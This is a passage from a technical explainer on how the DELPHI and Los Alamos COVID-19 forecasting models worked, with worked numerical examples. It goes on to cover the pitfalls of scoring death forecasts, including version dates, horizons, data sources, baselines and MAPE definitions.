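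The factor λ gives errors in deaths more weight because deaths are far fewer than cases. It is the latest case total divided by three times the latest death total, up to a limit of 10. For a state with 30,000 cases and 1,500 deaths, λ is about 6.7, so a miss of 100 deaths counts as much as a miss of about 667 cases. Cases still dominate in percentage terms. A 1% miss on deaths (15 deaths) counts as much as a miss of 100 cases, while a 1% miss on cases is 300 cases, which weighs nine times as much after squaring. DELPHI's death forecasts therefore relied heavily on case counts, a dependence IHME had tried to avoid in March.

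### If the 20% is wrong

The detection share was the least certain of the fixed quantities. The team didn't fit it to the data because, early in an epidemic, very different shares matched the data about equally well but led to very different forecasts. Antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the virus, covered only a few cities, counties and European countries, so the team used 20%, based on studies of places with earlier outbreaks. Officials in New Mexico were also assuming 20% in April.

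Suppose a state of ten million people has reported 100,000 cases. If testing detected 20% of infections, 500,000 people have caught the virus and 95% of the population is still susceptible. If it detected only one in 40, four million have caught it and 60% are susceptible. Assuming 20% when the true share is one in 40 would do little harm to a forecast for the next week or two, because the fit sets α and the response curve to match the growth in reported cases either way. Over several months, the forecast of deaths would be too high, especially if restrictions had ended, because fewer people would be left to infect than in the model.

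One in 40 is not an extreme figure. *Incorporating false negative tests in epidemiological models for SARS-CoV-2 transmission* estimates that infections in the Indian city of Delhi were 34 to 53 times reported cases on 10 July 2020, and deaths were 8 to 13 times reported deaths. By January 2021, the estimated ratios had fallen to 13 to 22 for infections and 3 to 7 for deaths.

That change over time causes a separate problem. If 1,000 people a day catch the virus throughout a month while better testing raises detection from 10% to 20%, reported cases double from 100 to 200 a day. A model that assumes a fixed detection share can match that rise only by estimating more infections, which would normally mean more deaths. If reported deaths stay flat, the fit has to compromise between cases and deaths, probably with a lower estimated share dying.

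The team later tested how much the fixed quantities mattered. They changed each at random, typically by up to about a fifth of its value, and refitted the model for the US states and six countries. Errors in forecasts a month ahead mostly changed by less than five percentage points. This suggests that small mistakes, such as a true share of 17% or 24%, matter little, but it provides little evidence about places like Delhi.

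### Second waves and falling death rates

The spring version of DELPHI could not reproduce the renewed rise in cases in June 2020. Until then the team had used scenarios to account for reopening. It assumed a date and raised the curve by hand from that point, by an amount based on its estimates of policy effects. The results were projections in the sense used earlier. In late June the team built resurgence into the model itself.

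*Where to locate COVID-19 mass vaccination facilities?* (2021) describes the later version, which adds a fourth phase to the response curve. This phase is a temporary bump in transmission with height *c*, peak day *t*<sub>jump</sub> and width σ. The paper plots an example with a turning day of 10, a time scale of 5 days, and a bump of height 1 and width 2 days that peaks on day 25. By day 25, the arctangent alone would have lowered the multiplier to 0.2. The bump raises it to 1.2, higher than on the turning day, and within about a week it is back near 0.2.

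So the later DELPHI could produce a second wave, but only once the data showed one coming. Before cases start rising, the data cannot determine when the bump should peak or how high it should be. Even during the rise, its height and width are hard to estimate, for the same reason that IHME could not distinguish a small bell curve from a large one before the peak. The bump also ends by itself, so a forecast made halfway through a resurgence includes a return to low transmission whether or not people change their behavior. The team later fitted the model to a rolling window of up to four months, so it could use the same bump again for a later wave.

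The other change concerned the share of people who die. As testing found more mild cases and treatment improved, this share fell, and a constant μ fitted to the spring would have forecast too many deaths in the autumn. The later version replaced it with

$$m(t)=m_0-\frac{2}{\pi}\,(m_0-m_{\min})\arctan(r_m t),$$

which starts at *m*₀ and falls toward a floor, *m*<sub>min</sub>, at a speed set by *r*<sub>m</sub>. With a start of 6%, a floor of 2% and *r*<sub>m</sub> = 0.01 a day, the share is 4% after 100 days. It cannot rise again, as it did in some places in December 2020 when hospitals filled up.

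These additions raised the number of fitted constants from seven to twelve. More constants make it easier to match past data, but they also give the fitting program more ways to get stuck on poor values that fit better than any close to them. The team ran a quick local search every day and a broader one every week, which could change the constants substantially, for instance when a new wave had begun.

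### The team's own test

To test the spring version, Li and colleagues fitted it on 28 April to data through 27 April and compared its forecasts with reported totals for the 15 days to 12 May. They calculated each area's average daily error as a percentage of the reported total, then took the median across areas.

| Region | Areas | Median error, cases | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | 8.5% | 7.8% |
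| Europe | 42 | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| Asia | 32 | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| Africa | 19 | 14.7% | 23.4% |
| South America | 11 | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| North America outside the US | 10 | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| Oceania | 2 | 3.2% | 12.0% |
| World | 167 | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Errors varied widely around the medians. For deaths in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, the error was below 3.3% in the best tenth of areas and above 25.1% in the worst tenth. Across all areas, the largest errors were in those with very few deaths.

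Li and colleagues repeat the headline figures of 6% and 11% in the abstract of their 2023 version, where they call them "two-week" errors. The figures are averages over the first 15 days, so the average forecast horizon is about eight days. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so the error on 12 May itself was probably larger than these averages.

The team scored the model on days whose data had not been used in the fit, and reported every region, including those where the model did badly. The test is therefore decent evidence that in late April 2020 DELPHI could project cumulative totals a week or two ahead in most of the places it covered.

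DELPHI's worldwide median error of about 11% on cumulative deaths is weaker evidence about its forecasts of new deaths. Suppose a region has 1,000 deaths on 27 April and then reports 40 a day. A forecast of 20 a day, half the true figure, would also have an average error of about 11% on the cumulative total. A forecast of no further deaths would have an average error of only 23%. Without the error of a simple rule for comparison, such as repeating last week's deaths, the 11% doesn't show how much the model's eleven states and response curve added.

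The test also covers only two weeks, when most areas still had restrictions and the assumption of a steadily falling multiplier was most plausible. Those weeks included no resurgence. The test scores only central estimates, so it doesn't measure how well the team judged its own uncertainty.

Li and colleagues also give two longer-range examples. On 17 April, when the United Kingdom had reported 100,000 to 110,000 cases, DELPHI forecast 220,000 to 230,000 by 12 May. For Russia, which had only 30,000 to 35,000 cases, it forecast 225,000 to 235,000 by the same date. Both forecasts proved accurate. The Russian one is impressive because it required a roughly sevenfold rise in under four weeks. However, both forecast cases rather than deaths, and the team picked the two countries to illustrate its results.

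The team repeated its test in the autumn with the later version, fitting it to data through 21 September and scoring its forecasts through 6 October. The median error on deaths fell to 4.8%, which the team credited to the falling death share. Some of the fall would have happened anyway. If a state with 10,000 deaths adds 40 a day, its total grows only 6% in 15 days, so a forecast of no new deaths would have an average error of about 3%.

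## How the Los Alamos model worked

The Los Alamos model was much simpler than IHME's or MIT's, and relied mainly on a growth rate for reported cases and a ratio of deaths to cases. The only full account of the method is the COFFEE document that Castro and colleagues posted in October 2021. The equations below come from that document, and they match the model of autumn 2020 better than the version the team released in April of that year.

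### From flu to COVID-19

The Los Alamos statistician Dave Osthus led the team whose flu model, Dante, won the CDC contest. Many flu forecasters use data on weather, travel and internet searches. Osthus's team found that extra data could make forecasts worse, so they built Dante almost entirely on weekly flu reports. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes a successor that runs in minutes instead of hours and would have finished second to Dante in the same contest.

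Dante learned from 20 years of flu seasons, but COVID-19 had no past seasons. The team first tried to make up for this with about a dozen inputs, such as the time people take to show symptoms and the number of people they meet. Phippen (2020), in *Computing for a cure*, reports that the team gradually cut these down to confirmed cases, confirmed deaths and population.

### Forecasting cases

Let *C* be the cumulative reported cases in a state, *S* the number of people still susceptible, and *S*₀ the number susceptible at the start. New cases on day *t* are

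$$c_t=\kappa_t\,\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_0}\,C_{t-1}.$$

The growth rate κ changes from day to day. While nearly everyone is susceptible, it is about the same as the daily percentage rise in cumulative cases, so a state that goes from 100,000 to 102,000 cases in a day has a growth rate of 2%. Nobody recovers in this model. The team usually set the initial susceptible pool at 55% of the population and subtracted only reported cases from it. In a state of ten million people with 100,000 reported cases, 98% of the pool is still susceptible.

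Before estimating κ, the team cleaned the counts. States sometimes report a backlog on one day, or correct an old total and produce a negative daily count. Chin and colleagues found a negative count in one Johns Hopkins series for New York on 19 April. COFFEE runs five outlier-detection methods on the data. If at least three of them flag a day's count, the program replaces it with an adjusted value.

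The program then takes the last 42 days of growth rates and fits a line to the first 28:

$$\log\frac{\kappa_t}{1-\kappa_t}=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\text{(effect of the day of the week)}.$$

The transformation on the left, called a logit, keeps the growth rate between 0 and 1. Some offices report few cases on certain days, such as Sundays. The weekday effect includes these regular dips in the forecast without counting each one as a slowdown. The program gives less weight to single days that would pull the line strongly, and drops terms that don't help.

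Extending the line for weeks would send cases toward either an explosion or zero. The team therefore blended the trend with the growth rate that would hold daily cases at last week's average. If ℓ is the logit of the growth rate *k* days ahead, then

$$\ell_k=\lambda_k\Big[w_k\min(\eta^*,\ell_k^{\text{trend}})+(1-w_k)\,\ell_k^{\text{flat}}\Big],\qquad w_k=1-\Big(\frac{k-1}{\omega}\Big)^2.$$

The weight *w* starts at 1, which puts all the weight on the trend, and falls to zero after ω more days. The cap η\* limits how high the trend can push growth, and λ gradually tilts the whole path up or down. The team used this blend because they assumed that people and governments act when cases rise and relax when cases fall.

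Suppose a state has 100,000 cumulative cases, a steady growth rate of 2%, and an average of 2,000 new cases a day over the past week. The forecasts below use an ω of 14 days and leave out weekday effects, the tilt and the shrinking susceptible pool.

| Days ahead | Weight on trend | Daily cases if growth stays at 2% | Daily cases with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 2,250 | 2,200 |
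| 14 | 0.14 | 2,590 | 2,100 |
| 28 | 0 | 3,410 | 2,030 |

The blended forecast peaks on about the ninth day and then settles near last week's level. Beyond two or three weeks, COFFEE's central forecast can therefore be close to one that simply repeats last week's level, unless the tilt moves it.

### Forecasting deaths

Deaths on day *t* are a ratio γ multiplied by average daily cases over the last ν days:

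$$d_t=\gamma_t\cdot\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{j=t-\nu+1}^{t}c_j.$$

The equation has no explicit delay between a positive test and a death, so the averaging window has to account for it. Cases in a 7-day window are three days old on average, and cases in a 35-day window are 17 days old on average. The document plots windows of 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 days.

If the example state has a death ratio of 1.5% and a 14-day window, the blended forecast is about 32 deaths on day 14, compared with 34 if growth stays at 2%. On day 28 the two forecasts are 30 and 45, so blending makes little difference to deaths in the first two weeks but a large one after that.

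The program estimates the ratio for each past day, fits a line to it with weekday effects as before, and extends the line forward, keeping it between a floor and a ceiling. Friedman and colleagues instead describe the ratio as constant over the forecast period. They may be simplifying or describing another version.

### When testing expands

The ratio of deaths to reported cases depends on how many infections testing finds as well as on how deadly the virus is. Suppose a state has 2,000 reported cases and 30 deaths a day, then expands testing and finds 50% more infections. Reported cases rise to 3,000 a day while deaths stay at 30, so the ratio falls from 1.5% to 1%. A forecaster who keeps using 1.5% will forecast 45 deaths a day, which is 50% too many. If the forecaster also mistakes the extra cases for growth and projects 3,600 cases a day, the forecast rises to 54 deaths, which is 80%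 too many.

COFFEE's trend in the ratio corrects for this only after the ratio has begun to fall, and it can overshoot. If the ratio falls from 1.5% to 1.2% over four weeks, the trend projects about 0.96% four weeks later. This is correct if testing keeps expanding at the same pace. If testing levels off, the ratio stays at 1.2% and the forecast is 20% too low, unless the floor stops the projected fall sooner.

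Changes of this size did happen. Slides in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Modeling & Forecasting COVID-19 in NM* (2020) show that EpiGrid, a separate model that simulates transmission, used death rates of about 4% in March and between 1.3% and 3% in November, depending on the area. Better treatment and younger patients can also lower the ratio, and the equation cannot separate these causes from testing.

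### From simulations to ranges

To get a prediction interval, the team ran the forecast many times with different random draws. In each run, the program

1. draws values for the cap, the tilt and the speed of the blend, favoring combinations that would have forecast the last 14 days of growth well;
2. draws the share of the population that can catch the virus, between 40% and 70%;
3. calculates cases day by day, then adds random reporting noise;
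4. draws an averaging window, floor and ceiling for the death ratio, and converts the cases to deaths.

A combination with half the squared error of another is twice as likely to be drawn. The reporting noise comes from a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is the expected count times (1 + α), with α estimated from the data. For 2,000 expected cases and an α of 50, the standard deviation is about 320, compared with 45 if cases occurred independently. With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for a given day would run from the 25th lowest value to the 25th highest.

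In early November 2020, the laboratory forecast 791 to 1,760 cases and 4 to 16 deaths a day for New Mexico over the following two weeks. The top of the range is about twice the bottom for cases and four times the bottom for deaths. The range for deaths includes uncertainty about the ratio of deaths to cases as well as about the number of cases.

The procedure still leaves out some uncertainty. Every run uses the same fitted trend line, as if its slope were known exactly, and the program adds no separate random noise to deaths. With a 28-day window, 27 of the days that determine tomorrow's deaths have already happened, so the case averages barely differ between runs. Ranges for the next few days are therefore likely to be too narrow. The spring version's ranges for New York did miss more often one day ahead than two weeks ahead, though its equations may have been different.

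In *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model*, Castro, Shelley and colleagues (2021) used COFFEE's case forecasts to predict hospital bed needs between September and December 2020. Their 90% intervals for the state contained only 47% of outcomes one week ahead and 88% four weeks ahead. They named overconfident case intervals as a possible cause, but their method of converting cases into beds could also have contributed.

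If a place had no deaths on more than 14 of the last 28 days, COFFEE draws each future day's deaths at random from those 28 days instead of using the death equation. If none of the 28 days had a death, it gives each future day a 1 in 29 chance of one. A surge in cases therefore does not change the death forecast for such a place. This matters most for counties, and Castro, Shelley and colleagues list cases and deaths for every US county among COFFEE's outputs. The three groups generally did not forecast county deaths, so Los Alamos was an exception, although the Hub did not accept county death forecasts.

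### Policy and distancing

COFFEE has no term for school closures, stay-at-home orders or mobility. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *what happens next*, Osthus says the team made "forecasts, not projections". The team relied on the data to reflect the effect of existing measures, so a new order changed the forecast only after it had changed reported cases. New Mexico's governor reimposed a strict lockdown on 13 November 2020, but the bed forecast of 25 November was still too high, probably because the lockdown had not yet affected the case counts.

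IHME's first model used the timing of each state's distancing measures to help set the peak and assumed that the measures would stay in place. DELPHI's spring version inferred the response to the epidemic from cases and deaths, as Los Alamos did, but its response curve allowed transmission only to fall.

### What the team had in April 2020

Sources from April 2020 broadly agree with COFFEE's description of the model. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts for the United States*, last reviewed on 19 April, calls the Los Alamos method a "statistical dynamical growth model accounting for population susceptibility". This matches the case equation, which includes a changing growth rate and the susceptible share of the population. The Associated Press reported that the team worked mainly from Johns Hopkins counts and did not model each state's distancing measures.

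According to the CDC page, however, the team assumed that existing measures would continue and that growth would therefore slow, whereas COFFEE assumed that people would relax when cases fell. Both assumptions make κ decline, because even a constant number of new cases is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. But under continued measures new cases could fall toward zero, which COFFEE's blend was designed to prevent in its forecasts.

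It is unclear how the Los Alamos model forecast deaths in April. *COVID-19 Models*, an overview by the health policy research organization KFF, describes assumptions about growth in both cases and deaths, which could mean that deaths had their own growth rate. It also gives the team's 8 April forecast for California of 138,100 cases and 4,082 deaths, or 3.0 deaths per 100 cases. The model may have calculated deaths as a share of cases, but a separate growth rate could have given the same figures.

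The team can't have used COFFEE's 42-day window everywhere in its first forecasts, because New Mexico's first case was on 11 March and the state had only 26 days of data by 5 April. The 2020 sources do not give the April equations, the number of days of data used, or the method for handling weekends and outliers. Chin and colleagues list raw Johns Hopkins daily counts as the model's training data, but the Los Alamos team could have cleaned them afterwards.

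The name COFFEE appears in New Mexico slides from 3 November 2020, as the "updated" Los Alamos forecasting model. The COFFEE document has a 2020 report number, so the team had probably written up much of the method a year before posting it. By December, Osthus described the model then in use as the seventh iteration, but the sources do not give dates for the earlier six. Scores for forecasts issued in April and May 2020 therefore measure one or more earlier versions, and are only indirect evidence about the equations published as COFFEE.

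## Lining up forecasts and death counts before scoring

To calculate a forecast error, an evaluator has to pick one version of the forecast, one target date, one kind of death count and one source for that count. Each choice can make the same model look better or worse. Chin and colleagues argue that evaluators should settle these choices in advance, as researchers do in a well-run clinical trial. An evaluator who settles them after seeing the results can easily favor one model unintentionally.

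### The version published on the day

All three groups kept replacing their forecasts as new data came in. IHME's forecast of total deaths in New York tripled between 27 March and 4 May, when it reached 32,132. New York had already counted 18,321 deaths by 30 April, according to *Published data* (2020) from the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that collected state figures. More than half of the deaths in the May forecast had already happened. Someone who took IHME's New York forecast from the website in mid-May and compared it with the count in June would have credited IHME with predicting deaths that had already been reported. One sign of this mistake is a forecast curve that closely follows the reported deaths, bumps included, for weeks after its supposed issue date.

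Running a group's current model on old data doesn't recreate its original forecasts. IHME dropped its bell curve after the curve had failed, so running its June model on March data would use knowledge that wasn't available in March.

Few groups made it possible to track versions of their forecasts. Friedman and colleagues reviewed 386 models and required dated copies of past forecasts, along with other conditions such as covering at least five countries. Only seven models qualified, including those of IHME, MIT and Los Alamos. They also warn that each name refers to a modeling group rather than a single model, because the models kept changing. An average score for IHME from March to June 2020 mixes three methods, so an evaluator has to split the record at 4 May and 29 May to judge each one.

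The Forecast Hub let teams replace a file if they had found a bug and confirmed that the new forecast used only data available at the original time. Of the 3,555 submissions in the 2022 evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, teams sent or changed 230 (about 6%) more than 24 hours after the deadline. The evaluators scored the latest version and relied on the teams' confirmation about the data. The Hub kept the replaced files, so anyone who doubts a correction can score the original. From April 2021, a team that withdrew a forecast had to leave a marked blank in its place, which made it harder to remove a bad forecast unnoticed.

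### Issue dates and horizons

Los Alamos published forecasts on Mondays and Thursdays, and a Thursday forecast can use three more days of data than one from the Monday before. Three days could change a forecast substantially in spring 2020, when IHME's New York forecast rose by half between 27 and 30 March. Comparing one group's forecast from the 27th with another's from the 30th would partly measure which group published later.

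The same problem can go unnoticed when forecasts have labels such as "one week ahead." Under COVID-19 Forecast Hub rules, a one-week forecast dated Sunday or Monday covers the week ending that Saturday, while one dated Tuesday or later covers the following week. All the forecasts in this table are "one week ahead" and cover the week ending Saturday 17 October 2020.

| Forecast date | Days to the end of the week |
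|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October | 11 |
| Thursday 8 October | 9 |
| Sunday 11 October | 6 |
| Monday 12 October | 5 |

If a forecaster expects deaths to grow 3% a day faster than they do, the forecast of daily deaths will be about 16% too high after five days and 38% too high after 11. An evaluator can account for this by counting horizons in days. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* does so for a similar archive, where forecasts labelled one to four weeks ahead were for 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead.

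A Monday forecast for the current week may also cover deaths that have already been reported. In the German and Polish archive, teams could see the counts for Sunday and Monday when they submitted. If deaths are spread evenly over the week, those two days make up two-sevenths of the total. The advantage of publishing late should therefore be large at one week and mostly gone by four, when three extra days are a small part of the horizon.

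The forecasts should also cover the same calendar period. IHME's New York forecasts from late March had to cover the climb and the peak in deaths, while the Los Alamos forecasts available to Chin and colleagues began on 16 April, the day of the highest national daily toll. Averaging each group's errors over all its forecasts would compare different tasks. Chin and colleagues compared forecasts issued on the same dates, and only up to the point where the shortest one ended. Friedman and colleagues used every release but grouped the errors by month of issue and exact number of weeks ahead.

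### Forecasts that assumed a policy

It is reasonable to score the groups' projections as forecasts because officials used them that way. But some groups published several scenarios, so the evaluator has to choose which one to score. In the earlier example, a group projected 90 deaths a week if a stay-at-home order remained and 200 if the governor lifted it, and the state reported 190. The error is 53% for the first projection and 5% for the second. An evaluator who always picks the closest scenario rewards groups for publishing many of them. A sign of this practice is that the scored scenario changes from release to release.

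Friedman and colleagues always scored the baseline or status quo scenario because they considered it the modelers' best estimate of the most likely course. The Hub tried to avoid the problem by asking for forecasts that covered uncertainty "across all reasonable future scenarios". A team unsure about the stay-at-home order should then have given a range that included both 90 and 200. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, seven of which explicitly assumed that distancing or other behavior would change during the forecast period.

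Assumptions about policy matter less at short horizons. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, so an order signed today can do little to change the number of deaths in that period. Over the four months of IHME's original forecast, the policy assumption could matter as much as anything in the model. Scores therefore mainly reflect the model at short horizons, but at long horizons they also depend on how well the modelers guessed what governors would do.

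A good score for the baseline scenario doesn't show that a group was right about the effect of a policy. Friedman and colleagues point out that this depends on the error in the difference between scenarios. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because only one scenario can happen.

### Daily, weekly or cumulative deaths

An error of 30 deaths is a much smaller percentage of a cumulative total than of one week's deaths. Friedman and colleagues used cumulative deaths for their main results because press and academic critics had mostly discussed that figure. Cramer and colleagues used weekly deaths. Comparing the first study's percentage errors with errors in weekly deaths makes forecasting look much easier than it was.

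DELPHI's published death forecasts were cumulative, so an evaluator has to subtract each week's total from the next to get weekly figures. That works for point forecasts but not for ranges. For example, a group might forecast 1,100 to 1,300 total deaths by one Saturday and 1,150 to 1,500 by the next. The range for deaths between the two dates depends on whether a high first total tends to go with a high second one, which the two ranges don't show. The Hub collected weekly and cumulative deaths as separate forecasts.

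Daily death counts often dip at weekends because reporting offices report less. The Hub stopped taking daily death forecasts in the summer of 2020. An evaluator can smooth the daily counts, but an average of past days lags behind when deaths are rising or falling. *JHU Cases and Deaths*, the documentation for a data service run by Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group, defines its average for 7 June as the average for 1 to 7 June. If deaths are falling by 5% a day, that average is about 17% above the current day's deaths, so a perfect daily forecast looks about 15% too low.

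### The baseline forecast

A forecast's error is hard to interpret without comparing it with the error of a simple baseline rule, and the result depends on the rule. Suppose a state reports 85 deaths one week, 100 the next and 120 the week after, and a model's forecast for the third week was 112, a miss of 8. Repeating the previous week's figure gives 100, which misses by 20, so the model looks good. Extending the previous week's rise gives 115, which misses by 5 and beats the model. An evaluator who chooses the baseline after seeing the scores can therefore make the same model look good or bad.

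The Hub created its baseline in May 2020. Its central forecast is the most recent week's deaths, and the range around it comes from past week-to-week changes. If a state that normally reports 100 deaths a week releases a backlog of 400, the baseline forecasts 500 for the following week and misses by 400 when reports return to normal. Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline's largest errors tended to follow such releases, while most other models handled the releases better. Part of a model's advantage over the baseline can therefore come from ignoring an obvious reporting artifact, which any official reading the numbers could also have done.

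### Which count of deaths

Chin and colleagues compared five public series of daily deaths in New York from 15 March to 5 June 2020. Two came from Johns Hopkins University, which published daily reports and a separate time series with later corrections. The others came from the *New York Times*, the COVID Tracking Project and USAFacts. The series differed substantially. The *Times* series was smoother than the others, and the two Johns Hopkins series did not line up with each other early on.

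The corrected Johns Hopkins series had a negative number of deaths on 19 April. This can happen because daily deaths are the difference between two cumulative totals. If the total is 14,000 on Saturday, and a source removes 400 deaths counted in error and adds 300 new ones on Sunday, the total falls to 13,900 and Sunday's count is −100. The counts for earlier days still include the 400 errors, so they are too high.

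Wang (2020), in *Coronavirus New York state update*, describes a jump that week in the Johns Hopkins count of New York deaths, which most other reports contradicted and which was later revised downward. Sam Wang, who ran a tracker of how fast deaths were doubling, guessed that Johns Hopkins had begun adding probable deaths, and switched his tracker to the *Times*. But the *Times* had a lower national count. Two days later a reader commented that it had 37,818 deaths nationwide, while Johns Hopkins had more than 42,000.

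A *probable death* is one that officials attribute to COVID-19 without a positive laboratory test, for example because a doctor listed the disease on the death certificate. Talking Points Memo's *NYC’s COVID-19 Death Toll Soars By 3,778 After Probable Cases Added* (2020) reports that New York City added 3,778 of them to its count on 14 April. They dated back to 11 March, according to Worldometer's *COVID-19 Coronavirus / April 14 Change in US Data* (2020). A data source could enter them all on one day or spread them over the five weeks, at about 108 a day. Entering them all at once creates a false surge. Spreading them raises the past counts, so forecasts that groups made in March from the lower figures look too low.

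The size of the effect depends on what the evaluator scores. The COVID Tracking Project has 17,638 deaths for New York by 28 April, and its count rises by about 342 a day over the next two days, or 2,390 a week. Suppose a forecaster on 30 April correctly predicts that this pace will continue, but the source adds 3,778 older deaths during the first week.

| Quantity | Forecast | Reported | Apparent error |
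|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly deaths, first week | 2,390 | 6,168 | 61% too low |
| Weekly deaths, second week | 2,390 | 2,390 | none |
| Cumulative deaths after one week | 20,711 | 24,489 | 15% too low |
| Cumulative deaths after two weeks | 23,101 | 26,879 | 14% too low |

A one-time distortion in the death counts severely affects weekly deaths, but only for one week, so it barely changes a median over many weeks. Its effect on cumulative deaths is smaller but lasts for the rest of the forecast. Differences between data sources also have a lasting effect on cumulative deaths, which is why *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* concentrates on weekly figures.

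Something similar to the table's first week happened in the *Times* series. According to Chin and colleagues, it counted only confirmed deaths in New York until 6 May and included probable ones from 7 May, which produced a spike. The New York Times acknowledges that it changed how it counted New York deaths several times. It also dated each death by the day officials announced it, as did Johns Hopkins according to Our World in Data's *Data on COVID-19 (coronavirus)*, so either series can jump when officials correct old records. States also differed in whether they reported probable deaths, so the same model could seem to do worse in one state than another because the definitions differed.

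The three groups trained their models on different counts. For New York, according to Chin and colleagues, IHME used the *Times* and Los Alamos used the Johns Hopkins daily reports. Forecasts from a model trained on confirmed deaths will look too low against a series that includes probable ones, however good the model is. IHME's record is especially hard to interpret because it introduced its hybrid model on 4 May, three days before the *Times* changed its definition. A change in its New York errors that week could have come from the new model or the new definition.

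Scoring each group against its own training data is fair to the modelers, but the groups are then predicting different things, and a smoother series is easier to predict. Scoring every group against one series makes the errors comparable but penalizes groups that trained on another. Chin and colleagues did both. IHME's forecasts came within 10% of the count most often when scored against the Johns Hopkins daily reports, and Los Alamos's when scored against the *Times* series, though neither group had trained on the series where it did best. Friedman and colleagues used a single source for each kind of place and shifted every forecast to match it on the day of release. If two models swap ranks when the evaluator switches series, the data don't support ranking one above the other.

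### The Forecast Hub's rules

The Hub fixed most of these choices before the deaths happened. Every Monday at 3 p.m. Eastern, it built its ensemble from each team's most recent valid forecast. Most teams submitted on Sunday or Monday, so their horizons differed by at most a day. Teams had to submit each forecast within a day or two of making it, although the Hub accepted occasional late files until January 2021.

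The COVID-19 Forecast Hub announced that it would score deaths against the Johns Hopkins counts and encouraged teams to train on them. Some teams used other data, but they knew which number they had to predict. Johns Hopkins revised its counts, however, so the version used for scoring also mattered. An early copy of the Hub's *Data submission instructions* names the "daily reports" as the figures for comparison, while Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts against the counts as they stood on 16 November 2021. By then Johns Hopkins had moved some backlogged deaths to the dates when they occurred or should have appeared, and left others where they were. Cramer and colleagues note in their description of the archive that researchers can recover older versions of the counts, which lets an evaluator check whether the forecast or the data behind it was wrong.

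For each death forecast, teams had to give 23 *quantiles*, which are values that the outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability. The levels are 1%, 2.5%, every fifth percent from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. These give a median and 11 nested ranges, including the 95% prediction interval, which runs from the 2.5% value to the 97.5% value. Without a common format, evaluators have to make assumptions to convert one team's intervals into another's. A University of Texas team in the New York comparison at first published only 90% intervals, so Chin and colleagues widened them to 95% by stretching them on a logarithmic scale by a factor of 1.96/1.64. This would turn a range of 80 to 125 around a forecast of 100 into one of about 77 to 131. The conversion assumes a normal, bell-shaped distribution on that scale, and if the Texas forecasts had a different shape, it would have caused some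 of the misses.

Cramer and colleagues did not score weeks in which the Johns Hopkins count of new deaths was negative, which happened 11 times, for instance when a state removed probable deaths from its total. The Hub accepted only forecasts of zero or more, so no team could have predicted these weeks correctly. The rule excludes only the extreme cases. If a state has 100 new deaths and removes 60 old ones, it reports 40, and every good forecast for that week is penalized. If a state adds 300 deaths by mistake and removes them a month later, the rule can exclude the second week but not the first. The models' rankings held up when Cramer and colleagues included and excluded individual outlying or revised counts. But their check covers 79 weeks and 50 states, so a few bad counts have little weight, whereas one revision could decide the result of a comparison limited to New York in April 2020.

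## Scoring the point forecasts

Once an evaluator has fixed the forecast version, the target date and the death count, scoring a point forecast takes one subtraction. If *F* is the forecast and *A* is the reported figure, then

$$\text{absolute error}=|F-A|,\qquad \text{percent error}=100\times\frac{F-A}{A}.$$

A forecast of 120 deaths against a reported 150 has an absolute error of 30 and a percent error of −20%, which is negative because the forecast was too low. Evaluators drop the sign to measure accuracy and keep it to measure *bias*, a tendency to forecast too high or too low. Friedman and colleagues print the formula with the subtraction reversed, which would give low forecasts positive errors, but their results follow the usual convention of negative errors for low forecasts.

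The choice between absolute and percent error determines which places most affect a model's score. By 30 May 2020, Wyoming had 16 deaths and New York City had 21,512, according to CDC's *Cases in the U.S.* (2020). A forecast of 32 deaths for Wyoming would have been off by 16, or 100%, while a 1% error for New York City would have been 215 deaths. Wyoming's error hardly affects a sum of absolute errors, but it counts a hundred times as much as New York City's in an average of percent errors. Friedman and colleagues used percent errors so that a few large epidemics would not dominate. They acknowledge that a forecast of three deaths where one occurred then counts as a 200% error, though it would matter little to a planner.

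Percent errors also favor low forecasts. Suppose a state's deaths next week are equally likely to be 50 or 200. A forecast of 100 will be either 100% too high or 50% too low, for an average error of 75%. A forecast of 50 will be either exactly right or 75% too low, for an average error of 37.5%. Both forecasts miss by 75 deaths on average, but the low one is probably more dangerous for a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

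### What MAPE stands for

Studies usually summarize many forecast errors as one number, the mean or median absolute percent error. Both are abbreviated MAPE, and either can be taken over days, places or both. The table shows invented absolute percent errors for one model in three states.

| State | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead | Mean over the three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
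| B | 5% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 80% | 40% |

Friedman and colleagues take the errors at one exact horizon and report the median across places, which here is 20% at two weeks. For DELPHI, Li and colleagues average each area's errors over the days, then take the median across areas, which here gives 10%. A study of one state, like the New York study by Chin and colleagues, can't take a median across places, so there the term usually means a mean over days, which is 40% for state C.

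The DELPHI team called its 11% error on deaths a "median absolute percentage error" in 2020 and a "median mean absolute percentage error" in 2023. The second name is accurate, because the figure is based on errors averaged over the first 15 days. It therefore can't be compared with a two-week figure from Friedman's study.

A median also hides extreme errors. If state C's error at 14 days were 800% instead of 80%, the median would still be 20%. Friedman and colleagues chose medians because a few very large errors would otherwise have dominated the results. That is reasonable for describing typical performance, but an official in state C would want to know about the 800% error.

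### Two sets of forecasts from early May 2020

In spring 2020, the news site FiveThirtyEight published a tracker of national death forecasts from several groups. *Are the Coronavirus Models Too Pessimistic?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, recorded the tracker's figures on several dates, rounded to the nearest thousand. CDC's archive can't confirm the national figures for 1 May, because its page for that day, *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), omits IHME and includes Los Alamos forecasts only for states.

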